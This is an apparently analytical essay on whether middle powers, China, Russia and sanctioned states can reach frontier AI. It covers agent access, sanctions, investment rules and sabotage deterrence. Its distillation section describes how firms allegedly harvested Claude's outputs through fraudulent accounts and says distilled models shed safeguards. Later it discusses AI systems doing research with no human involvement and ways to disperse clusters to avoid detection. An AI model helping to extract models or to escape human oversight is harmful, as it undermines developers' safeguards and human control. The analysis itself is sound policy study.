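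The leading laboratories now use their own AI agents for much of their research, so an outsider that can't buy equally good agents needs more people or more time to do the same work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Allies can usually buy access, but Woodward and Rogoyski use the June order to show that this access can end within days.

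It is hard to say how much time the agents save. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and were about 50% more productive. But people can misjudge this badly, as they did in a trial that the research organisation METR ran in early 2025, where 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Agents have improved a great deal since both studies, so neither measures the current effect.

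Even very fast AI agents help only with the work they can do. Suppose they do half of a project's work five times as fast. The project then takes 60% as long as it would without them (0.5 + 0.5/5), so a project that takes 24 months with agents would take 40 months without them. If they can do 80% of the work at that speed, a project that takes 24 months with agents would take about 67 months without them. The difference is smaller if researchers spend most of their time waiting for training runs, since writing code faster doesn't make the chips any faster.

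An accusation against Alibaba is indirect evidence that the best agents matter. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to research model architecture. If the accusation is true, Alibaba's engineers found Claude useful enough to use despite the ban, even though Alibaba makes strong models itself.

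An outsider can run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 instead. The outsider would lose most on long tasks, where Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models. Leicht suggests that a coalition could also offer to run American agents on its own chips, which would save the American developers computing power and give them a reason to sell access. This arrangement would stop working if the US government objected.

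### What distillation transfers

Distillation lets an actor benefit from some of the leaders' know-how without having the people who hold it. The actor collects a stronger model's answers to many prompts, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts during reinforcement learning. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

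A developer that owns the stronger model can use the model's text as well as the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token at each step. These probabilities show which other tokens were nearly as likely. Commercial services reveal few or none of these probabilities, and many also hide the model's full reasoning, so an outsider learns less from each answer.

Distillation works best for skills that examples can show, such as writing code, using software tools and solving problems in steps. Anthropic says the Chinese companies concentrated on these. It works less well for broad knowledge. The small model distilled from R1, for example, nearly matched R1 in mathematics but did much worse on graduate-level science. Developers also don't learn from distillation how to run a cluster or choose an experiment. Anthropic adds that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

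A company that relies on distillation also needs a newer model to learn from whenever leading developers release a better one. Anthropic says that it released a new model while MiniMax was collecting answers from Claude, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba. A longer report in the autumn named at least seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi and SenseTime.

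| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, autumn report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused of reselling access to American models |

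Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, which is about 7,700 for each of its 13 million exchanges (an exchange is one request and its answer). At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.2 trillion tokens. This is hundreds of times the 4 billion tokens that were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, but only about 12% of the text used to train A.X K1. So even the largest alleged campaign could improve a model a great deal without replacing its main training run.

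The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports another accusation by Anthropic, that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. Anthropic says Moonshot did this nearly 300,000 times in ten days. Some of the requests contained Chinese police material, and one came from a user who Anthropic thought was probably connected to the Chinese military. If this is right, the companies exposed their own government's information to an American competitor.

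OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). The White House had earlier said that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3.

The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that China's commerce ministry said earlier American allegations had no "factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to suppress Chinese AI companies. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng says that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well.

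Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that independent researchers found no evidence for the distillation claim, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Moonshot also had little time to distill Fable after foreign customers regained access, since it announced Kimi K3 only about two weeks later. But it could have used Fable before the June withdrawal, or used other Claude models, so the dates don't rule out distillation.

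Anthropic's counts are detailed, but outsiders can't check them against its records. The company says that it traced accounts through technical data and that other companies saw some of the same activity. It competes with the accused developers and supports export controls, so it benefits if people believe that Chinese progress depends on American models. Even accurate counts wouldn't show how much the answers improved any model. Fortune (2026) asked where copying ends and normal industry practice begins. Training on answers from a competitor's model can break the terms of service, but the developers accusing Chinese companies also distil models.

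Large-scale distillation probably happened, but it doesn't follow that it explains most of China's progress. Epoch AI's rough estimate that distillation reduced the computing power needed severalfold still seems reasonable. A budget based on Chinese developers' costs may therefore be too low for an actor that can't use the leaders' models.

### Can developers stop it?

Anthropic says it has built systems that look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, tightened its checks on new customers, and begun sharing information with other developers and cloud companies. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers.

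These measures have had mixed results. Zhipu allegedly gave up on Fable because its defences were too strong, but then turned to an older Claude model. The autumn report, which covers May to July, describes more than ten times as many exchanges as the February report. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the figures are no evidence that the February measures stopped the practice. Anthropic also says SenseTime bought records of Claude's answers from data vendors, and blocking accounts can't recover text that vendors have already sold.

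An actor might instead steal a developer's weights, which would give it a finished model but not the skills to build the next one. A developer can fully prevent distillation only by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then lose the revenue that helps pay for the next training run.

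## What sanctions and trade pressure add

Sanctions can stop a company from paying for almost anything, not just the goods covered by export controls. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops Russia's GigaChat model, is subject to both. In April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States froze the bank's American assets and barred Americans from dealing with it. In June, the European Union removed it from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. An ally that starts a frontier project against American wishes is more likely to face tariffs or a threat to the military support it receives than sanctions.

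### How the pressure reaches an AI project

| Measure | What the project loses | How soon it bites |
|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | Money and property held abroad | Days |
| Exclusion from banking | Ordinary ways to pay foreign suppliers and staff | Weeks |
| Investment ban | Foreign capital for expansion | Years |
| Ban on cloud and software services | Hosted tools at first, later updates and support | Days to years |
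| Loss of maintenance | Spare parts and the manufacturer's engineers | Years |
| Threats against third countries | Suppliers and banks that had stayed neutral | Months |
| Tariffs | Export income for the country that pays for the project | Months, though a threat can work in days |

Loss of capital does more damage in AI than in most industries because the price of keeping up rises so fast. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that frontier training costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a developer that can afford one frontier run today could pay for only a sixteenth to a 150th of one in four years if its budget stayed flat. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, lost its foreign investors in stages. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares within days of the invasion, and in February 2024 its Dutch parent agreed to sell all the Russian businesses, as BTW Media's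 *Yandex Cloud and the margin politics of Russian compute* recounts.

Sanctions can restrict trade from countries that never adopted them, because suppliers there fear penalties. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16% lower than a year earlier. Exports for all of 2024 still rose by about 4%, which suggests that many traders found other ways to get paid.

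Skilled people can leave even faster. A Russian industry association estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had left Russia by late March 2022, a month into the war in Ukraine (Fortune, 2022). The association said they were leaving because sanctions had cut off the technology they needed for their jobs.

Hardware that is already installed lasts much longer. About half of the 419 failures in Meta's Llama 3 run came from the chips or their memory. If each of those had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. At that rate, an owner who couldn't replace any would still have about three-quarters of them after three years. Many such faults disappear after a restart, so the real loss is probably slower. Insurance is an even weaker constraint on a state, because a government can cover the risk itself. Russia's central bank did this in 2022 by expanding the state reinsurer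 when foreign reinsurers withdrew.

### What Sber and Yandex have trained since 2022

In June 2022 Yandex published YaLM, a model with 100 billion parameters that it had trained for 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Yandex's three supercomputers at the time had nearly 3,800 A100s in total. Their rated 16-bit performance equals that of about 1,200 H100s, less than 1% of the cluster needed for Grok 4.

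Yandex put its first YandexGPT into its voice assistant, Alice, in 2023. In 2024 it said version 4 was nearly on par with OpenAI's GPT-4o on open-ended questions. More recently it has built on other developers' work. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex* says the company started its Alice AI model from open-source weights and trained it further on its own data.

Sber, Sberbank's technology group, has kept training large models. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the company's description of its 2026 flagship, reports that the model has 432 billion parameters, with 28 billion active for each token, but doesn't state the amount of training data. If Sber used 10–15 trillion tokens, as the developers of similar models have, the main run took 1.7–2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

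On 15 tests that Sber chose, its GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averages 60.1, compared with 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from late 2025. GigaChat fixes 42.6% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, against 44.8% for DeepSeek's model. On Terminal-Bench 2, which sets longer tasks on a computer's command line, it scores less than half as much (13.5% against 29.2%). These figures probably understate DeepSeek's lead, because the comparison seems to use its model without extended reasoning. DeepSeek reported about 73% on SWE-bench Verified with reasoning switched on, though in a different test set-up.

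Sber's own scores for its models may be unreliable. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, found that the open GigaChat models of the time did much worse than competing American and Chinese open models. He thought the scores for Sber's closed versions, which nobody else could check, looked "wildly high".

It is unclear which chips Sber used. Bryanski reports for Reuters, in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*, that Russian companies train AI on supercomputers from before the war. But Sber says it trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra "in native FP8", an 8-bit number format. Nvidia's A100 has no circuits for this format. Nvidia introduced them with the H100, which reached customers only in late 2022, so Sber probably had some chips newer than those in the prewar supercomputers.

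Bloomberg reported in October 2024, citing trade records, that an Indian drug company had sent Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, in five months. The records don't identify the recipients. If each server held eight accelerators, the shipments contained about 8,900, less than 6% of the number in the Grok 4 cluster. An earlier Russian plan called for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*. Even all ten together would have fewer chips than xAI needed in 2025.

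Chinese chips have not filled the gap yet. Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) reported in May that Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, hoped to run GigaChat on them. A person with knowledge of his talks in China told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Huawei is already under American sanctions and has less to fear from selling to Russia than a Chinese bank does, so a shortage of chips is a likelier obstacle than fear of sanctions. ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth of one model of Huawei's Ascend chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. In January, Sberbank paid about $356 million for 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, but Element makes no AI accelerators. Russia aims to reach only the 65-nanometre class of chipmaking by 2030.

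Russian companies may also try to use chips in friendly countries. Bryanski reports that a new decree, which President Putin signed after Ukrainian drones targeted data centres in Russia, lets them use data centres abroad if the security services agree. In November 2026 Kazakhstan's president said Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in his country. Freedom Holding, a large bank, is ordering up to 300 servers there with Nvidia's B300 chips, or up to 2,400 chips at eight per server. Under the American rule on remote access, the seller would need a licence if it knew that Russian companies would use more than roughly 330 of them. There is no evidence that Russian companies will use any of the chips, and Freedom's founder gave up his Russian citizenship and cut his business ties to Russia.

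### How much of Russia's lag comes from sanctions

Gref said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, and that Chinese models were about as far behind American ones. Computerra's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей* (2026) reports that he blamed a lack of computing power, because Chinese developers can run many more experiments in parallel, and that he thought Russia was otherwise their equal. BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли* (2026) reports that the head of AI development at Yandex agreed that Russia was behind.

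An estimate of six months looks optimistic, since the DeepSeek model that GigaChat 3.5 Ultra roughly matched was more than nine months old when Gref spoke. Still, the lag has not clearly grown. The Moscow Times' *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (2025) notes that in November 2024 Sber announced a score of 80% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and that American models had reached that score over a year earlier.

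The gap in computing power has grown much wider. YaLM took about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fourteenth of what Google had used for PaLM two months earlier. By the estimate above, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra took at most a 200th of what Grok 4 did. Open models and published methods probably explain why the lag in capability hasn't grown as much. GigaChat uses an attention design that DeepSeek invented and published, and Russian customers can also run Chinese models directly. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models handled only 54% of the text on its business platform in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen handled 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%, partly because they are cheaper and easier to pay for.

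South Korea helps show what Russia might have done without sanctions. Its economy is about the same size and it can buy American chips freely, yet training its A.X K1 model took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the estimate for Russia's GigaChat. So sanctions and chip controls account for little of Russia's distance from the frontier today, and lifting the sanctions in 2022 would probably not have given it a frontier system by now. But Nvidia announced in October 2025 that South Korea's government and companies would get more than 260,000 of its newest chips, and Russia can't order even a tenth as many. The restrictions therefore account for much of the difference in what the two countries could build next.

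*Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) gives more weight to causes inside Russia, such as weak property rights and courts that don't protect entrepreneurs. Some of Kiselev's evidence predates the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's stock market was worth 45% of GDP in 2020, compared with 80% in China and 195% in the United States, and research spending has hardly changed as a share of GDP since 2010. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* traces the weakness in hardware to the collapse of the Soviet chip industry, which was already 10 to 15 years behind. But sanctions made the domestic problems worse. Yandex's founder now runs Nebius, a Dutch company that sells AI computing power to Microsoft under a multi-billion-dollar contract, and Kiselev thinks no company based in Russia could have won it.

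### Iran and North Korea

Much less is known about either country's AI work, and neither has published a model near the frontier. In Iran, sanctions at first helped local technology companies by keeping foreign competitors out, and in the 2010s the country had its own versions of Amazon and Uber. Kiselev says members of the elite then seized the successful companies, and many founders gave up.

North Korea is under stricter sanctions than any other likely builder. A United Nations resolution of December 2017 bans selling it nearly all machinery and electrical equipment, including ordinary computers. Its hackers can still raise money. The FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. If they could launder all of it, that sum would buy 30,000 to 40,000 H100s at the prices of diverted chips. A cluster of 160,000 H100s would draw about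 224 MW before cooling, roughly 8% of the country's average electricity output by South Korean estimates. No public evidence suggests that North Korea has tried to build one.

### American limits on investing in Chinese AI

Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models with more than 10^25 operations of training compute. The limit is 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The rule also bans investment in AI meant only for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Above 10^23 operations, Americans may invest but must notify the Treasury. Investing in the development of DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 operations, would have required only a notification, although a company that plans a larger model can come under the ban. Americans may still buy publicly traded shares.

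In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law in the annual defence bill. The statute also covers Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro government in Venezuela, and it adds supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the list of technologies. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations, and the 2025 rule applies until those take effect.

American money used to matter to Chinese AI. CSET found that from 2015 to 2021 American investors took part in deals worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised, though other investors supplied part of that sum. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the 2025 investment rule, which is hard to do because American venture investment in China had already been falling for years. Chinese developers have found other capital. Zhipu and MiniMax together raised almost $1.2 billion when they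 listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, more than three times what they had spent on R&D computing in a year. Chips are scarcer than money for China, so the investment rule probably adds little to the chip controls.

### Does the threat work before a project starts?

Research on nuclear weapons gives a reason not to judge sanctions by their effect on the countries under them. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions rarely stop a weapons programme that is already running but do deter states from starting one. Leaders who depend heavily on American trade and protection consider the risk of sanctions and decide not to start. Only governments that are already isolated go ahead, so the sanctions that are actually imposed mostly fail.

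Miller tests this with data on countries from 1950 to 2000. American laws of the late 1970s made sanctions against proliferators nearly automatic, and afterwards states that depended on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons. South Korea, one of his detailed cases, gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in January 1976, after Washington threatened its reactor loans and the alliance itself.

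On this reasoning, Russia, Iran and North Korea would be a biased sample for judging how sanctions and trade pressure affect AI. The states most vulnerable to American pressure are rich allies, and none of them has begun a frontier project on the scale Leicht describes. However, a price of $500 billion would explain that just as well, and there seems to be no public case of an ally starting such a project and dropping it after an American threat.

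The comparison has other weaknesses. A penalty deters a government only if the government expects it, and no American law provides for sanctions against an ally for training a large model. Building AI is legal and popular, whereas most states have signed a treaty against acquiring nuclear weapons. CNAS counted 184 government-backed AI projects, which suggests that few governments expect punishment for smaller efforts. An unfinished AI programme is also worth more than an unfinished bomb, because the chips and weaker models remain useful, so the risk of having to stop halfway deters governments less.

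Because AI is a commercial industry, a builder has many sellers to approach and free models to start from, which no nuclear programme had. But those sellers are companies with large American revenues, and they may refuse a doubtful customer long before any law requires them to. Deterrence in AI may therefore work better on suppliers than on governments. An assessor can look for evidence of this in the contracts that a project fails to get.

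### China's rare-earth controls

China can also apply trade pressure of its own. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes how China tightened its controls on rare earths in April and October 2025. These metals go into strong magnets and many electronic parts, and China refines most of the world's supply. The October rules also required licences for foreign-made products that contained traces of Chinese material.

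The April controls caused shortages within weeks. In May, Ford stopped production at its Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets. After the October rules, the two governments reached a truce. China suspended the rules for a year, and Washington suspended its extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, a measure that had lasted about six weeks. China's strongest known form of pressure thus led the United States to suspend a recent restriction, but the main chip controls, which were older, stayed in place.

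### Could middle powers do the same?

Leicht proposes a similar defence, a "coercion shield", for a middle-power project. If the United States stopped selling it chips, the coalition would withhold ASML's lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory. Nvidia can't make its products without these, so it would have a strong reason to lobby Washington on the coalition's behalf. The coalition would demand only that the United States keep selling chips. Leicht thinks American officials would rather tolerate a project they expect to fail than endanger their own supply.

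He calls this "a highly risky bet", and there are several reasons to think it would fail.

- The coalition would suffer first. It would have few chips when the sales stopped, while the world's chip factories could keep running the EUV machines they already own. Refusing to service those machines would work faster, but the first companies to suffer would be Taiwanese and South Korean.
- The most useful members may stay out. Leicht himself doubts that South Korea or Japan would reliably join, and without South Korea the coalition would have little memory to withhold.
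- Washington could answer an embargo by cutting off the American parts that ASML's EUV machines need.
- Europe decides slowly. The EU's law against economic coercion gives the Commission up to four months to examine a case and governments another eight to ten weeks to rule on it. The Commerce Department can restrict exports with a letter.

The United States could also retaliate in areas other than technology. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and resumed after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Canada is one of the three founding members that Leicht considers most likely, and most of the others rely on American forces for their defence. China does not rely on the United States for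 protection or need its permission to export, which is a large part of why China's threats are believable.

The United States could also break up the coalition by rewarding a member that left. Leicht gives the example of offering Britain large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. He suggests that members commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance, in a form they can't take back. That would make leaving expensive but also make governments more reluctant to join.

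García-Herrero and Dutta propose that several countries pool enough computing power to keep essential services running if a supplier cut them off, and negotiate from that position. They aim to make dependence reversible and don't claim that the pool would end it. The pool would need far fewer chips than a frontier project, so Washington would have less reason to block their sale.

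## What retaliation, sabotage and reputation can deter

A government that can't stop a rival's AI project by cutting off its money and chips might try to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers would do this to any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

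A state with the only superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and the rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't use them. They would therefore disable any project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would not start one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says the clearest trigger for an attack would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close.

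The threat of an attack deters only if rivals can detect the project, the attack would work, the builder believes it will come, and the attacker expects to keep the fighting limited. Critics have challenged all four assumptions.

MAIM also applies mainly to the United States and China. It would apply to a middle-power coalition only if the coalition got close to the frontier, because the danger to rivals comes from the gap between the leader and everyone else. A project two years behind the leading developers gives nobody a reason to fear domination, though rivals could still attack it for other reasons, just as Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others because it can't compete in AI. A European project might therefore have to guard against Russian sabotage even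 if the United States tolerated the project.

### How visible a project is

Electricity is the hardest thing for a frontier project to hide. The table assumes 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting hardware.

| Project | H100s or similar chips | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's A.X K1 | 1,536 | 2 MW |
| Matching Grok 4 two years late, if methods improve threefold a year | 18,000 | 25 MW |
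| Grok 4 in 90 days | 160,000 | 224 MW |
| A frontier run of mid-2026, on trend | 800,000 | 1.1 GW |

The larger projects need substations, cooling equipment and many months of construction, which satellites can photograph. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated the power and computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and intelligence agencies have better sources. But a 2 MW cluster would fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre, where outsiders would probably never notice it.

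Chip orders reveal a project only if the buyer uses normal channels. Nvidia would know about a lawful order for 160,000 chips, but diverted chips are much harder to count. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for China is more than five times the lower end.

Recruitment is also hard to conceal. A project like Leicht's would hire many of its staff from a few American companies, which would notice them leaving. If the researchers then stopped publishing, that would be another sign of the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

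Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. They could also miss a real advance. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials because it owed much to better algorithms, which don't show up in a count of chips. An intelligence recursion would be even harder to spot, since chips that run AI researchers look much like chips that serve customers. Developers already use AI agents for much of their research, so a recursion may have no clear start date.

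Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to spy on them. They also say most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Arnold agrees that American laboratories are easy to spy on, but thinks Chinese ones are harder because of their close ties to the state. Governments will also hide their projects better as they become more afraid of attack, so spying may be least effective when a rival most needs it. A government that catches a spy in its laboratory also can't easily tell whether the spy came to monitor its work or steal it.

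An actor could also spread its chips out. Splitting 160,000 chips among 50 sites would put 3,200 at each, drawing about 4.5 MW per site, which could pass for ordinary business. The actor would still have to order just as many chips, though, and a big training run would be slower because the sites would have to exchange results over long distances. Dispersal works better for experiments, which can run separately. It also makes an attack harder, because no single strike would stop most of the work.

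### Whether an attack would work

Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are very vulnerable because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and the chip supply chain is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, answer that the owner could rebuild a data centre or move the training to another one. Mazarr, who works at the American research organisation RAND, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

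Destroying a data centre mostly delays a project, because the researchers keep their knowledge and any copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Whether a delay is enough depends on the builder's goal. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 2.2 in six months. A builder trying to match them would therefore need more than twice as much computing power after a six-month interruption. A builder seeking a fixed capability would reach it six months late.

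Theft might make sabotage unnecessary, since a rival with a stolen model has less to fear. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. But a thief with fewer chips could still fall behind, because it could run fewer copies of the model and do fewer experiments.

### Whether the builder would believe the threat

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of an attack gives a state little reason to abandon its AI project, because the project is the main thing it would lose in an attack, and it would lose that anyway by giving up.

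Trying to build frontier AI is worthwhile if pV is greater than (1 − p)L, where V is what the builder gains if it succeeds, L is what it loses if somebody stops it, and p is its chance of success. If L is a tenth of V, the builder should try whenever its chance is above about 9%. If L is as large as V, it needs a chance above 50%. Sabotage that only destroys some buildings therefore deters much less than sabotage that might lead to war.

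Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even if the project continues, because the builder has to divert money from research to protection and may choose slower methods that alarm its rivals less. This is plausible, but it changes the claim, because slowing a project or making it more cautious does not stop the state from building.

The attacker may also be afraid to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Governments also treat AI training as legitimate business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over something that looks harmless, especially while most policymakers regard superintelligence as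 science fiction. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to shift in the same way, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. Their example is that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the US government has never said exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. The example is weaker than it looks, because rivals have had little reason to attack the grid in peacetime, whereas MAIM assumes they would have a very strong reason to attack an AI project.

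There are few precedents. Ukrainian drones have targeted data centres in Russia, but the two countries were already at war. States have attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had a bomb. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it.

Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance of a delay of six months or more. By his definitions, however, the first two steps already produce that delay, so its chance is 42%, and 25%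 is the chance that the United States also backs down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that sabotage is more likely to slow a leading project than to make its government abandon it.

### Whether the fighting would stay limited

Supporters of MAIM want states to agree on a ladder of responses that starts with mild interference and reserves physical attacks for last. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities and avoid protecting them too heavily. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, points out that this plan weakens as projects get better at resisting cyberattacks and covert sabotage, because the milder responses stop working and a rival can threaten only missile strikes.

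Arnold worries about a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to. He argues that peace held in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other could always strike back, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine. But a doctrine under which governments keep attacks ready could make a mistaken attack more likely.

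Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and then make their own systems harder to attack. He expects AI to advance unevenly through many small steps, so that no single moment gives one side complete dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. This advice contradicts MAIM, which depends on projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. If governments follow the RAND analysts' advice and disperse and harden their data centres, they will weaken the threat of sabotage for everyone.

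### Partners who leave and voters who object

An American government that wants to stop an allied project has easier options than sabotage, such as rewarding members that leave. If a project depended on five large contributors, and each independently had a 90% chance of staying for four years, the chance of keeping all five would be 59%. The real risk may be higher, because each departure raises the cost for those who remain.

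Airbus, which Leicht uses as a model for public ownership, had this problem early on. The British government withdrew in 1969, three years before the first Airbus flew. Rolls-Royce had won a contract to build engines for an American airliner, which made the European one less attractive to Britain. The project survived because the British company Hawker Siddeley kept making the wings, partly funded by West Germany. A member that hosted a large share of a frontier AI project's chips would be harder to replace.

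Leicht would discourage departures by having members hold shares in the company, which they would forfeit if they left early. Outside countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting a vote. He would also have each member appoint a "project czar", a senior politician who keeps the project and the member's government informed about each other. But a new government can dismiss the czar, and may care less about losing shares that its predecessor bought.

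France, Italy, Spain and Poland all have national elections due in 2027, within about eighteen months of the project's notional start in June 2026. A model could not be ready until 2028 even if everything went well, so candidates could campaign against a very expensive project that has not yet produced a model.

AI is not popular. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 16% were more excited than concerned. Leicht expects opposition to grow as people lose jobs and criminals misuse the technology. He thinks a public project might escape some of the blame because it wouldn't have to sell addictive products or attract consumers. That may help with complaints about chatbots, but a government would still have to explain why it was building a technology that worries voters.

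China's leaders face no competitive elections, so they can sustain an unpopular project for longer. They still have to worry about slow growth and unemployment, which affect how much they can spend.

### When reputation matters

A bad reputation can stop a project only if other people act on it. Researchers may refuse to join, investors to fund it, suppliers to sell to it, journals to publish its work, or universities to collaborate. A state that already has its own staff, money and chips would lose little from these refusals.

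Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the best-known success of employee protest. In 2018 its employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone video. About 4,000 signed a letter saying Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

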